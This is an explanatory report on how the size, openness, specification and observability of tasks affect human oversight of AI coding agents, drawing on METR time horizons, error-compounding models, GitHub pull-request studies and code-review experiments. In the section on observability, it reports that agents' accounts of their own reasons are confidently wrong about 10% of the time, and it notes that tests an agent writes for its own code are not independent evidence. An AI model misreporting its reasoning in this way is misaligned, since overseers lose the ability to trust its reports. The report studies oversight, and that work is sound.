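# How task size and observability affect human oversight of AI coding agents

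## What does overseeing a coding agent involve, and what makes a task small or observable?

An AI coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to develop software toward a goal someone has described in words. It plans the work, edits files, runs commands and tests, and returns finished code. Professional developers use agents such as Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot. Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, reported in 2026 that the share of projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025 on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together.

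Coding agents make mistakes, so someone has to oversee them by keeping them on the intended goal, finding errors in their work and getting those errors corrected. Oversight is effective when it finds and corrects the errors. A developer can spend an hour reviewing an agent's output and feel reassured, but still miss a serious error. How well oversight works may depend on how much the developer hands over at once, which can range from a change that takes minutes to check to a whole system whose code nobody will read in full.

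### From request to merged code

Suppose someone discovers that a web service for booking meeting rooms accepts a booking from 3 pm to 2 pm. A developer asks an agent to "reject bookings that end before they start" and to write tests for the new rule.

Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes what happens next as a loop in which the agent gathers context, acts, verifies the result, and repeats until the task is complete. Here it would search the project for the code that creates bookings, read it, add a comparison of the two times, and run the tests. An automated test is a short program that gives the software a known input and compares the output with the expected result. One test might submit the 3-to-2 booking and pass only if the service refuses it, while another might submit a 2-to-3 booking and pass only if the service accepts it.

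GitHub's Copilot agent does this work in a temporary environment and on a branch, a parallel version of the project. It cannot write directly to the main version. Each saved set of changes is a commit. When the work is ready, the agent or the developer opens a pull request, a proposal to add the changes to the main code. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, a reviewer sees a description and discussion, the commits, the results of automatic checks, and the diff, which shows line by line what the change adds and removes. For the booking rule, the diff might be four new lines in one file and twenty in a test file.

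The automatic checks come from continuous integration, a setup that builds the software and runs its tests whenever someone commits a change. According to GitHub's *Continuous integration*, the result of each test then appears in the pull request. After review, someone merges the pull request, which applies the changes to the main code. If a project requires approvals, GitHub does not count approval from the developer who asked Copilot for the work, so a second person has to review it.

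Developers usually undo a faulty merged change with a revert. GitHub's *Reverting a pull request* describes this as a new pull request that undoes the old one, and it can run into conflicts, for instance when later work has altered the same lines. A revert restores only code, so if a faulty version of the service had already accepted fifty impossible bookings, they would remain in the database. Anthropic describes a similar limit for Claude Code. The tool copies each file before editing it so that a user can rewind, but these copies don't cover actions on databases, outside services or live deployments.

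### What developers do when they oversee an agent

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews with 17 developers about how they supervise agents at work. The researchers, all at Microsoft, found four forms of oversight, two of which take place before the agent writes anything.

A priori control means setting limits in advance. Developers configure the agent's permissions, write standing instructions about the project, and forbid certain actions. One developer kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while another had barely changed the default settings.

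In co-planning, which starts once there is a goal, the developer and agent draft a plan together. The developer corrects it and sometimes writes the few central lines of code to show what they mean. Developers also split large jobs into pieces they can test separately. One developer had found that without this, an agent left to itself would decide an important technical question one way and, hours later, decide it differently in another part of the same project. It is hard to judge how much detail is enough, since at some point explaining the job takes longer than doing it.

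Real-time monitoring means following the agent's steps during the run and intervening when something goes wrong. The developers rarely did this. Some noticed problems through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. One found that an agent seldom recovered after a correction, so it was better to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

The developers talked most about post hoc review, which means checking and correcting finished work. They reviewed more thoroughly when the stakes were higher. One developer read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Review was laborious because they had not written the code and understood it only superficially. After each correction, they also had to review everything again in case the agent had changed something elsewhere.

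So the developers took shortcuts. Some checked the agent's plan and assumed that the code followed it. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee of correct code, although tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. *Position*, a 2026 paper by Wang, Yang and colleagues on the neglect of human users in coding-agent research, adds that tests are not independent evidence when the same AI writes both the tests and the code. Other developers skimmed summaries and lists of functions for anything odd. Developers also tended to trust the agent when the work was unfamiliar. One released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these habits as necessary adaptations to more output than anyone can absorb. That may be right, but interviews cannot show how many errors each habit lets through.

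Whether people should read all of an agent's code is also unsettled. In *The Code Nobody Reads*, Osmani (2026) withdrew his earlier advice to review every generated line, but he still holds that every change needs some review and a person responsible for the decision to release it.

The sample is small and leans toward people who should be good at overseeing coding agents. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at the researchers' company, thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience, and all used agents at work at least weekly. The researchers acknowledge that the division into before, during and after partly reflects the order of their interview questions, though *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) identifies similar stages of planning, monitoring and review.

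For the question of task size, a more important limit is that the interviews mostly describe supervision of small tasks and offer little guidance on what people do when an agent works for hours. On production software, these developers mostly delegated small jobs, which one of them put at "few dozen seconds to a minute" of agent time. Runs of 15 to 25 minutes occurred, but mainly on prototypes or among the heaviest users. The researchers suspect that hardly anyone monitored the agent because these small jobs left little to watch. The interviews date from July and August 2025, and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found Claude Code working on its own for longer. Short exchanges were still typical in those data, with a median turn of about 45 seconds according to figures quoted in the newsletter Latent Space.

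### Size, openness, specification and observability

When developers call a task "small", they often mean several things at once. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, separates many of these meanings, listing complexity, duration, uncertainty, subjectivity, verifiability and reversibility as distinct characteristics of a task. The scheme is conceptual and isn't backed by measurements, but the distinctions are useful. Four properties matter most for coding agents.

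A task's size is how much work the developer delegates at once. One can measure it by the time a skilled person would need, or by the number of lines and files the change touches. These measures can give very different results. For example, a two-line fix may take a day to find, while renaming something in 400 files may take ten minutes.

Openness is how many decisions about goal, design or scope a task leaves to the agent. It doesn't necessarily increase with the task's size. For example, "Write a friendlier error message" is a tiny task that leaves almost all of these decisions to the agent.

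A specification states, before the work begins, what the result must do and what must not change. GitHub recommends that a task for its agent include a clear description of the problem, complete criteria for an acceptable solution, and pointers to the relevant files. A good specification can set exact requirements and still leave the design open. For example, a developer could ask an agent to speed up the room search by any means, provided that 10,000 recorded searches return the same rooms as before, each in under a fifth of a second.

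Observability is how easily a person can tell what the agent did, whether the result is right, and what state the system is now in. The term comes from older research on automation. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argued that people need to see what an automated agent is doing and will do next. They paired this with "directability", the ability to redirect the agent. An agent can be observable but hard to redirect, as it was for the developer who could see an agent going astray and still had to restart it.

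It helps to divide observability further, because a developer may have one part of it without the others:

- *The result.* Can a person find out whether the code does what it should? A failing test makes an error a visible defect. An error in work that passes every available check is a silent defect.
- *The process.* Can a person find out what the agent did? The main source is the trace, the record of its commands, their results and its own commentary. GitHub displays this during a run, and each commit by its agent links to the full log. The commentary is less dependable than the record of commands. One developer in the interviews estimated that an agent's account of its reasons was wrong about 10% of the time, and confident all the same.
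- *The state.* Can a person find out which version is now running, which data have changed, and what is half finished?

The booking service shows how these properties tend to move together. Suppose the developer's other idea is simply to tell the agent "rewrite the booking service". With invented but plausible sizes, the two requests compare like this:

| | "Reject bookings that end before they start", with tests | "Rewrite the booking service" |
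|---|---|---|
| Size | Under an hour for a skilled developer; about two dozen lines in two files | Months for a skilled developer; tens of thousands of lines |
| Openness | A few minor choices, such as the wording of the refusal | Language, database, design, and which old behaviour to keep |
| Specification | One rule, with tests that express it | Four words; most real requirements exist only in the old code and its users' habits |
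| Observability of the result | Try one bad booking and one good one | Hundreds of behaviours, and no list to check them against |
| Observability of the process | A trace that takes minutes to read | A trace too long for anyone to read through |
| Observability of the state | One new rule; stored bookings untouched | Bookings may sit in the old system, the new one or both during the move |

The narrow task still carries some risk. The agent might apply the rule to new bookings but not to edits of existing ones. If the tests only create bookings, they will all pass while the service still accepts impossible times through the edit page. A gap in the specification would then have caused a silent defect in a two-dozen-line change. A team could also make the rewrite much easier to observe, without making it smaller, by replaying a year of real requests through the old and new versions and comparing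 the responses.

Some large tasks are easy to check. If a developer asks an agent to rename "customer" to "guest" throughout the code, in 400 files, the developer doesn't have to read the whole diff. They can run a standard renaming tool on a fresh copy of the code, compare its output with the agent's, and inspect any differences. Tomašev and colleagues put formal proofs and formally verified code at the most easily checked extreme, where an automatic check can largely replace trust in whoever did the work.

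Now suppose the service holds a room for 30 minutes while the user pays, and the developer asks the agent to cut this to five. The diff is one line, the request is closed, and the specification is exact. Whether the change is harmless depends on how long real payments take. A reviewer can't learn that from the diff or from the tests, which use a stand-in payment system that responds instantly. If some banks need six minutes, the service will release rooms that people are still paying for and sell them twice.

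### From errors to harm

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, give the relation between an agent's errors and a person's checking a simple form. When a worker delegates a whole task, the chance that it ends well is

*a* + (1 − *a*) × *d* × *w*

where *a* is the chance that the AI gets it right, *d* is the chance that the worker detects an error if there is one, and *w* is the chance that the worker then does the task correctly. With the values they use for illustration, 0.65 for *a* and 0.75 for *w*, a worker who checks nothing succeeds 65% of the time. One who detects half the errors reaches 78%, and one who detects them all reaches 91%. Detection rises with effort in the model, but each further bit of effort buys less.

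The model stops when the worker hands in the result. Software goes on running, and people can sometimes repair the damage afterwards, so recoverability belongs in the account too: how quickly and completely someone can locate and undo the effects of a mistake. The harm that finally gets through is roughly

errors made × share not caught × average harm per uncaught error × share of that harm not undone

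If an agent makes 20 errors and reviewers catch 16, four get through. If those four would each cause a day of trouble on average, and the team can undo three quarters of the total, one day of trouble remains. This is only simple accounting, and the average can hide a single error that does more harm than all the others combined.

A rewrite will usually contain more errors than a one-rule change because it is larger. A fair comparison is therefore between one large delegation and the many small ones that would add up to the same work. Observability affects both what reviewers catch and what a team can repair later. After the payment change, the team can quickly restore the 30-minute limit, but it still has to work out which rooms the service sold twice, and to whom.

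## Do coding agents make more mistakes on larger tasks?

Agents fail more often on tasks that would take a person longer, at least when the task has clear instructions and a program can score the result. But one large task doesn't necessarily produce more mistakes than the same work done in small pieces. An agent that gets one step in a hundred wrong will make about one error over a hundred steps, whether it does them in a single run or in ten runs of ten. Dividing the work mainly changes how soon somebody can notice the error and how much the agent has built on it by then.

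### Success rates by task length

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of software tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to agents. METR then fits a curve for each agent that predicts its chance of success from the human time, as *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. Agents usually work several times faster than people on these tasks, so the horizon doesn't measure how long an agent can run unattended.

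Horizons have grown quickly. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 3 could do tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a year after that. METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 with an estimate of "at least" 16 hours, because it couldn't reliably measure longer horizons with the tasks it had at the time.

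Estimates of long time horizons are imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, notes that the test has few very long tasks. The human times for these tasks are also often estimates, because METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the analysis to allow for errors in the human times. A systematic error of plausible size moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but barely changed the rate of growth, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

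A 50% success rate is also a low standard for code that people depend on. At 80% success, the estimated time horizon for Opus 4.6 falls from about 12 hours to about 1 hour 10 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

### Clear tasks and open-ended ones

METR's original tasks come with full instructions and a clear test of success. This helps separate the effect of a task's size from the effect of its open-endedness, but it leaves out much of what makes professional work hard. In follow-up work, METR found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their output as a whole than when it scored the output automatically, because code can pass its tests without being good enough to merge.

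In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its tests (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). One new task was to design an evaluation of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

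Newsroom America also reports that OpenAI's models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are at best a rough guide because they compare an extrapolation with companies' in-house measures. The direction of the gap is believable, though, and suggests that a task's length in hours is a poor predictor of failure unless one also knows how clearly the task was specified.

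METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The assessment gives no error rates, but if it is even roughly right, error rates from a year ago are probably too high for well-specified tasks today.

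Anthropic's figures for its own use of Claude Code suggest that open-ended tasks, too, have become much less of a problem. The earlier figures here come from *RSI Is the New AGI*, a summary of Anthropic's data:

| Type of task | Success, September 2025 | Success, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | Under 80% | About 90% |
| Routine | 65% | 90% |
| Substantial | Under 40% | Over 80% |
| Open-ended | Under 20% | 76% |

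In eight months, the gap between trivial and open-ended tasks shrank from around 60 percentage points to about 14. In one open-ended task, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the system and little else. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the debugging flag that caused the crashes, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days.

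Anthropic counts a session as a success if another Claude model reads it and decides that the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. An engineer who overlooks a silent defect won't correct it, so a session can count as a success even when the code is wrong. Engineers also choose which tasks to delegate, and their choices may have changed over the eight months. The crash was an easy case in one respect, because it was easy to see whether the jobs had stopped crashing.

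### How small errors add up

The simplest explanation for why longer tasks fail more is that every step carries some risk. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and one wrong step spoils the result. Two steps both succeed with probability *p* × *p*, and *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. For an agent that is right 99% of the time at each step:

- 10 steps succeed with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.
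- 100 steps succeed with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.
- 300 steps succeed with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

Suppose a developer checks only the finished result of a 100-step task and restarts the agent from the beginning if the result is wrong. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.366, so the task takes 1 ÷ 0.366 = 2.73 attempts on average, or about 273 steps. If the developer instead checks after every ten steps and repeats only those ten when they contain a mistake, each group of ten takes 1 ÷ 0.904 = 1.106 attempts on average. That is about 11 steps per group and 111 for the whole task.

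Even in this simple model, the smallest pieces aren't always the best, because checks also take effort. Ten pieces need about eleven checks on average, while the single run needs fewer than three. If every check takes as much effort as ten steps of work, the total effort is equivalent to 221 steps for the ten pieces and 301 for the single run. Four pieces of 25 steps would take less than either, at 180.

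So far the checks have been perfect. Suppose instead that the developer catches only some of the faulty work and accepts the rest without realising. The same formulas then give these results for the 100-step task:

| Share of faulty work the check catches | One run of 100 steps | Ten pieces of 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% correct, 273 steps | 100% correct, 111 steps |
| 90% | 85% correct, 233 steps | 90% correct, 109 steps |
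| 50% | 54% correct, 146 steps | 60% correct, 105 steps |
| None | 37% correct, 100 steps | 37% correct, 100 steps |

Dividing the task doesn't help if the check catches no failures. If the check catches half of them, dividing the task saves a good deal of work but raises the chance of a correct result only from 54% to 60%. The table assumes that a developer is equally good at spotting a fault in ten steps of work and in a hundred. If people catch a larger share of the faults in small pieces, dividing the work has a second and possibly more important advantage.

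The model also has a continuous form. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed it for METR's data in a 2025 essay, *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* Instead of a risk per step, the agent has a constant risk of failure, or hazard, for every minute of human work that the task represents. The chance of success on a task of length *t* is then

*S*(*t*) = e^(−λ*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

where λ is the hazard and *h* = ln 2 ÷ λ is the half-life, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step has a half-life of 69 steps. The half-life fixes every other horizon as well. The agent would reach 80% success at about a third of its half-life, and 99% success at about one seventieth. For a half-life of 12 hours, these would be tasks of nearly four hours and of about ten minutes.

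### Where the model goes wrong

The estimates for Opus 4.6 don't fit this pattern. Its 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes, less than a third of what a 12-hour half-life implies. Multiplying the success rates of short tasks also underestimates its success on long ones. Twelve hours of work is about ten 70-minute pieces, and an agent that succeeded at each piece 80% of the time would complete all ten only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), while METR estimates a 50% success rate for a 12-hour task.

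One reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty. METR tested an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of these tasks and always failed on another third. METR normally runs each task six times, and if an agent had a 50% chance of success on every run, it would succeed on all six for only about one task in 64. Much of the risk therefore depends on whether the task contains something the agent can't do. If it does, running the agent again won't help much, and neither will dividing the task, unless somebody else does the difficult part.

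The risk of failure doesn't rise steadily with task length either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for the AI hardly changed for tasks between two and 30 minutes long, but rose steadily with length outside that range. If the risk of failure were constant for each minute of task length, an agent that failed 1% of two-minute tasks would fail 14% of half-hour ones. Fithian's result suggests that cutting a half-hour task into two-minute pieces does little to make the agent more reliable, although the pieces may still be easier for a person to check.

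Agents also correct themselves. In the basic model, one wrong step makes the whole task fail, but a coding agent that runs a failing test can read the message and try again. If the agent notices and repairs nine out of ten of its wrong steps (a figure invented for illustration), the risk per step falls from 1% to 0.1%. Its chance of completing 100 steps then rises from 37% to 90%, and its chance of completing 300 steps rises from 5% to 74%. A wrong step can matter very little when the agent can measure its own results, as in a test that Anthropic runs on each new model. The model has to make a piece of training code run faster while it still passes a fixed set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it, and repeats, so it can discard an attempt that slows the code down, losing a little time. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview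 reached about 52-fold in April 2026.

An agent can make this kind of repair only if it can see that something is wrong. If it misreads the request at the start, it may write code and tests that share the misreading, and every test will pass. Its later errors then aren't independent, because they all follow from the first one. In this case, an early check by a person is worth more than the model implies, since it could prevent all the later errors.

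Dividing a task can also introduce errors. Ten pieces may each be correct but fail to work together, for example because two store times in different time zones. Some work is also hard to divide. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals the next problem and makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a team could share them out. Its long time horizons therefore describe the work that is hardest to divide, and are a poor guide to jobs like renaming something in 400 files.

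### Evidence from pull requests on GitHub

Researchers have also looked for an effect of size in ordinary software projects. Many use AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 33,596 of these pull requests, opened by five agents in projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a "like"). Maintainers, the people who run a project, had merged 71% of them.

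The unmerged pull requests tended to be slightly larger. The researchers measured the difference with Cliff's delta, which is 0 when two groups overlap completely and 1 or −1 when they don't overlap at all. It was 0.17 for lines changed, 0.10 for files changed and 0.24 for failed automatic checks, with the unmerged group higher on all three. A delta of 0.17 means that a randomly chosen unmerged pull request has more changed lines than a randomly chosen merged one about 58% of the time. Each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of merging. The paper also says that each additional line lowers the odds by about 1%, but this looks like a mistake, since the coefficient it reports works out to roughly 0.3% per thousand lines.

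The type of task made more difference:

| Type of task | Share merged |
|---|---|
| Documentation | 84% |
| Continuous integration | 79% |
| Build setup | 74% |
| Bug fixes | 64% |
| Performance improvements | 55% |

Some of this could reflect which agent did which work, because maintainers merged 83% of the pull requests from OpenAI's Codex and only 43% of those from GitHub's Copilot. But the pattern also appears within Codex's pull requests, where the rate was 92% for documentation and 68% for performance. This is probably because maintainers can judge documentation by reading it, but need measurements to confirm that code runs faster. Ehsani and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and performance work may simply be harder.

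Another analysis of the same pull requests found even less evidence that size matters. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, Pham and Ghaleb (2026) excluded pull requests that were still open and found that maintainers had merged 77% of the agents' pull requests, compared with 83% of a comparison group written by people. The number of files and directories changed had no significant association with merging. Each additional commit was associated with about 5% lower odds of merging, but a pull request can have many commits because the task was large or because the agent kept having to fix its work. Pham and Ghaleb advise maintainers to give agents narrow tasks, which may be sensible, but their results on size only weakly support it.

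Lines and files are crude measures of how much work a change involves. Most of the AIDev pull requests were also small, with a median of 90 lines in three files in Pham and Ghaleb's analysis, so the data mostly show differences among small changes.

Whether a pull request gets merged is also a weak measure of its correctness. Ehsani and colleagues read a sample of unmerged pull requests and could classify 562. No person had engaged with 228 of these, 142 duplicated other pull requests, and only 133 had faults in the code, mostly failed builds or tests. One maintainer rejected a pull request with the comment "This is a LOT to review, would really prefer smaller granular PRs". In such cases, a large change stays unmerged because it is tiring to review, whether or not it contains more mistakes.

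In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) found much the same in another sample from AIDev. Only 36% of the rejections they inspected were clear failures by the agent. Another 31% came from the project's workflow, such as duplicated or superseded work, and 33% had no visible reason. Of the merged pull requests, 15% needed a reviewer's feedback or corrections first, while 79% were merged with no visible revision after review. Some of those were surely fine, but we can't tell from the record how carefully anyone read them, and a defect that nobody noticed would also have been merged.

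Tracing later bugs back to the change that caused them is a more direct measure of correctness. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with the same number by people, all in popular Python projects. The agents' changes introduced bugs about as often as the human ones, or less often, and most of the differences weren't statistically significant. Maintainers again merged narrow, well-defined tasks more often than those that needed a broad understanding of the project. The bug comparison covers only merged pull requests, so it can't show how agents would have done on the larger jobs that people kept for themselves.

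All of these pull requests are old for this field. Those in the two largest studies date from December 2024 to July 2025, and the Python data stop in November 2025. GPT-5, which came out just after July 2025, had a horizon of a little over two hours, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within the next seven months. Developers probably hand over more at once now, so merge rates for 90-line changes by mid-2025 agents are a poor guide to how often a current agent makes mistakes on a week's worth of work.

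## Do reviewers miss more mistakes in larger changes?

Reviewers probably miss a larger share of the mistakes in larger changes. In the most direct experiment, developers found 59% of the defects in a small change but only 35% of those in two larger ones. The evidence is weaker for the popular advice to keep changes under 200 to 400 lines. When researchers split one change into two, reviewers didn't find more defects. All these experiments used code written by people, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to coding agents.

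### Code inspections at IBM

Research on this question goes back to Fagan's 1976 paper, *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, which describes how teams at IBM checked programs before testing them. About four people each studied the material alone. They then met, and one of them, usually the programmer, talked through it piece by piece while everyone looked for errors. A moderator recorded the errors and later made sure the programmer had fixed them.

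Fagan's schedule for inspecting operating-system code allowed 150 lines an hour. Sessions were limited to two hours because most teams found fewer errors after that, so one session covered about 300 lines.

Fagan judged an inspection by the share of existing errors it found. Nobody knows how many errors a program contains, so the total used is the number found by inspections, tests and users. At the insurer Aetna, inspections of the design and code of a 4,439-line program found 38 errors per thousand lines. The programmers' own tests found another eight per thousand, and acceptance tests and six months of use found none, so the inspections had caught 82% of the known errors.

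These figures show that careful reading can catch most errors, but Fagan didn't compare large changes with small ones. The recommended speed isn't a fixed limit. Aetna's team inspected its code at 539 lines an hour, more than three times the rate for operating systems, presumably because a business application was easier to follow. Fagan also warned that the results might not be typical.

Later work supports the idea that effort per line matters. *A Code Inspection Model for Software Quality Management and Prediction* (1988) used results from several hundred inspections and later testing to relate effort per thousand lines to how effective the inspection was. If that relation holds, a large change is a problem mainly when reviewers don't give it proportionally more time.

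### Where the 200-line limit comes from

The advice to review no more than 200 to 400 lines at once comes mostly from a study that SmartBear, a software company, ran at Cisco Systems and finished in May 2006. For ten months, 50 developers reviewed every change to Cisco's teleconferencing software before it entered the main code. The study covered 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines, according to SmartBear's summary on the website CM Crossroads. Reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines in reviews of more than 200 lines. SmartBear concluded that 200 lines was a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum, and that reviewers should read no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour, for at most an hour at a time.

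SmartBear had a commercial interest in the study because it sells Code Collaborator, the tool Cisco's developers used for the reviews. Conley (2009), in *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, went through the full account and noted several other weaknesses. SmartBear didn't fully trust the defect counts in its database, so it counted defects in a random sample of 300 reviews. Reviewers had found no defects in 61% of these. SmartBear also counted any code change that wouldn't have happened without the review as a defect, which could include a clearer variable name.

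A more basic problem is that SmartBear measured reviewers' performance by the number of defects they found per line. This works only if large and small changes contain defects at the same rate, and they may not. Large changes often include code that has only been moved or renamed, where there is less to get wrong. The highest scores would also come from small changes even if reviewers were equally thorough with all of them, because finding one defect in a 20-line change gives a score of 50 defects per thousand lines, while a reviewer would have to find 50 defects in a 1,000-line change to match it.

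The measure is ambiguous, and SmartBear itself interpreted it in two ways. In about 15% of the reviews, the author had added notes to guide the reviewer, and reviewers found hardly any defects in these changes. SmartBear's theory was that the authors had spotted their own mistakes while writing the notes. But when reviewers found few defects per line in large changes, SmartBear took it as a sign that they were missing defects. SmartBear did read a sample of the annotated reviews and saw reviewers thinking for themselves, but Conley suspected that the notes had made reviewers less critical.

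The study also found that the number of defects reviewers caught per hour hardly depended on the size of the change. The rate was below 20 in 94% of reviews. If reviewers find defects at a steady rate and lose concentration after about an hour, they will miss more in a large change simply because they run out of time. In that case, a team could review a large change well by spreading the review over several sessions.

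The advice has mostly spread without these doubts. SmartBear still advertises that the number of defects per line is "almost zero after 400", and a textbook chapter by Duerschmid in *Modern Code Review* presents a "400-Line Rule" as one of several rigid limits on human attention. The chapter also cites an analysis of 212,687 pull requests in which 66% to 75% of all detected defects were in changes of 200 to 400 lines. Those figures can't show what share of the defects reviewers caught at each size, because that would require knowing how many defects there were to find.

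Google is another common example, because its developers almost always review very small changes, according to a 2018 case study by Sadowski and colleagues. This shows that a large company can work in small steps, but not that Google's reviewers catch more mistakes as a result, since Google also differs from other companies in its tools, tests and staff.

### Experiments on size and splitting

Experimenters can avoid the problem of unknown defects by planting defects themselves. Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019), in *Associating working memory capacity and code change ordering with code review performance*, asked 50 developers, nearly all of them professionals, to review three changes to a text editor. The researchers had added almost all the defects. Participants could read the code but not run it, so the results are about silent defects. The times per line below are calculated from the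 averages they report.

| | Small change | Large change A | Large change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines shown | 31 | 490 | 233 |
| Files | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Defects | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| Average share found | 59% | 35% | 35% |
| Average review time | 8 minutes | 24 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Time per line | 16 seconds | 3 seconds | 7 seconds |

Some of this difference could be because the defects in the large changes were harder to find, so the researchers also compared a single type of defect, passing two values to a function in the wrong order. Participants found it 76% of the time in the small change and between 32% and 40% of the time in change A, which contained two such defects. This is good evidence that the same kind of mistake is easier to miss in a larger change.

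The number of lines can't be the whole explanation, though. Change A was twice as long as change B, but reviewers found the same share of defects in both. Much of A was code moved from one place to another, while B had more complicated logic.

Everyone in the experiment reviewed the small change first, so tiredness may have lowered the later scores. Tiredness probably wasn't the main cause of the drop, because participants were about as good at finding the swapped values in their second large review as in their first. Another limitation is that the code was unfamiliar and had far more defects than usual. The true drop may also be bigger than the measured one, because 37 people gave up during one of the large reviews, and they had done worse than average on the small one.

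If large changes are harder to review, splitting them should help. di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, tested this with 28 professional developers and students. The change they reviewed, to a version of Pac-Man, added behaviour for one of the enemies and moved some existing code that all the enemies shared. Half of the participants received it as one pull request, and the rest received it as two, one for each purpose. Both groups saw the same 100 or so lines, with three planted defects.

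| | One pull request | Two pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found, out of 42 | 20 | 17 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Average review time | 14 minutes | 13 minutes |

Splitting reduced false alarms, which was the only statistically significant difference in the table. It didn't help reviewers find more defects or finish noticeably sooner. With 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit, and an earlier study by Tao and Kim found that students did better on review tasks when the changes were separate. The experiment tested separating two purposes in a change of only about 100 lines, already well within SmartBear's limit, so it provides little evidence about dividing 2,000 lines into ten parts.

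### Files at the end of the list

Reviewers also pay less attention to some parts of a change than to others. GitHub lists changed files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, gave 106 people a change with five files of similar length. They planted one defect in the first file and another in the last, and swapped the two files for about half of the participants.

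The first defect was a missing check for one membership level in a discount rule. When its file came first, 34 of 56 people (61%) found it, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when the file came last. The second defect was a missing instruction that caused a program to charge the wrong shipping cost. It was found by 52% of people when its file came first and 43% when it came last, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants had the first file on screen for about eight and a half minutes on average, and the last for six. Most said afterwards that the file's position had made no difference to them.

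This happened with only five files and about 250 lines. Many changes are longer. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 pull requests that changed at least two files. Each additional file lowered the odds that any given file received a comment by about 8.7%. If that effect is constant, the odds for a file in a 12-file change are about 40% of those for a file in a two-file change. This measures visible attention rather than missed defects, since a reviewer may have read a file carefully and left no comment because they found nothing wrong.

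Rahman and colleagues also tried to measure missed defects, and found a less clear pattern. They counted a file as having had a hidden bug if the next pull request to change it included a bug fix. By this measure, over 60% of files in changes of two or three files had bugs, compared with 35% in changes of exactly ten files and 59% in changes of more than 20. The measure seems to overcount missed bugs, so these figures are weak evidence that very small changes are as risky as very large ones. The researchers identified bug fixes by words such as "fix", "error" and "fail" in commit descriptions, and a later fix may have nothing to do with the earlier change. A rate of over half also seems too high to represent real bugs that a reviewer missed. The differences were small overall and give little reason to prefer ten files to three.

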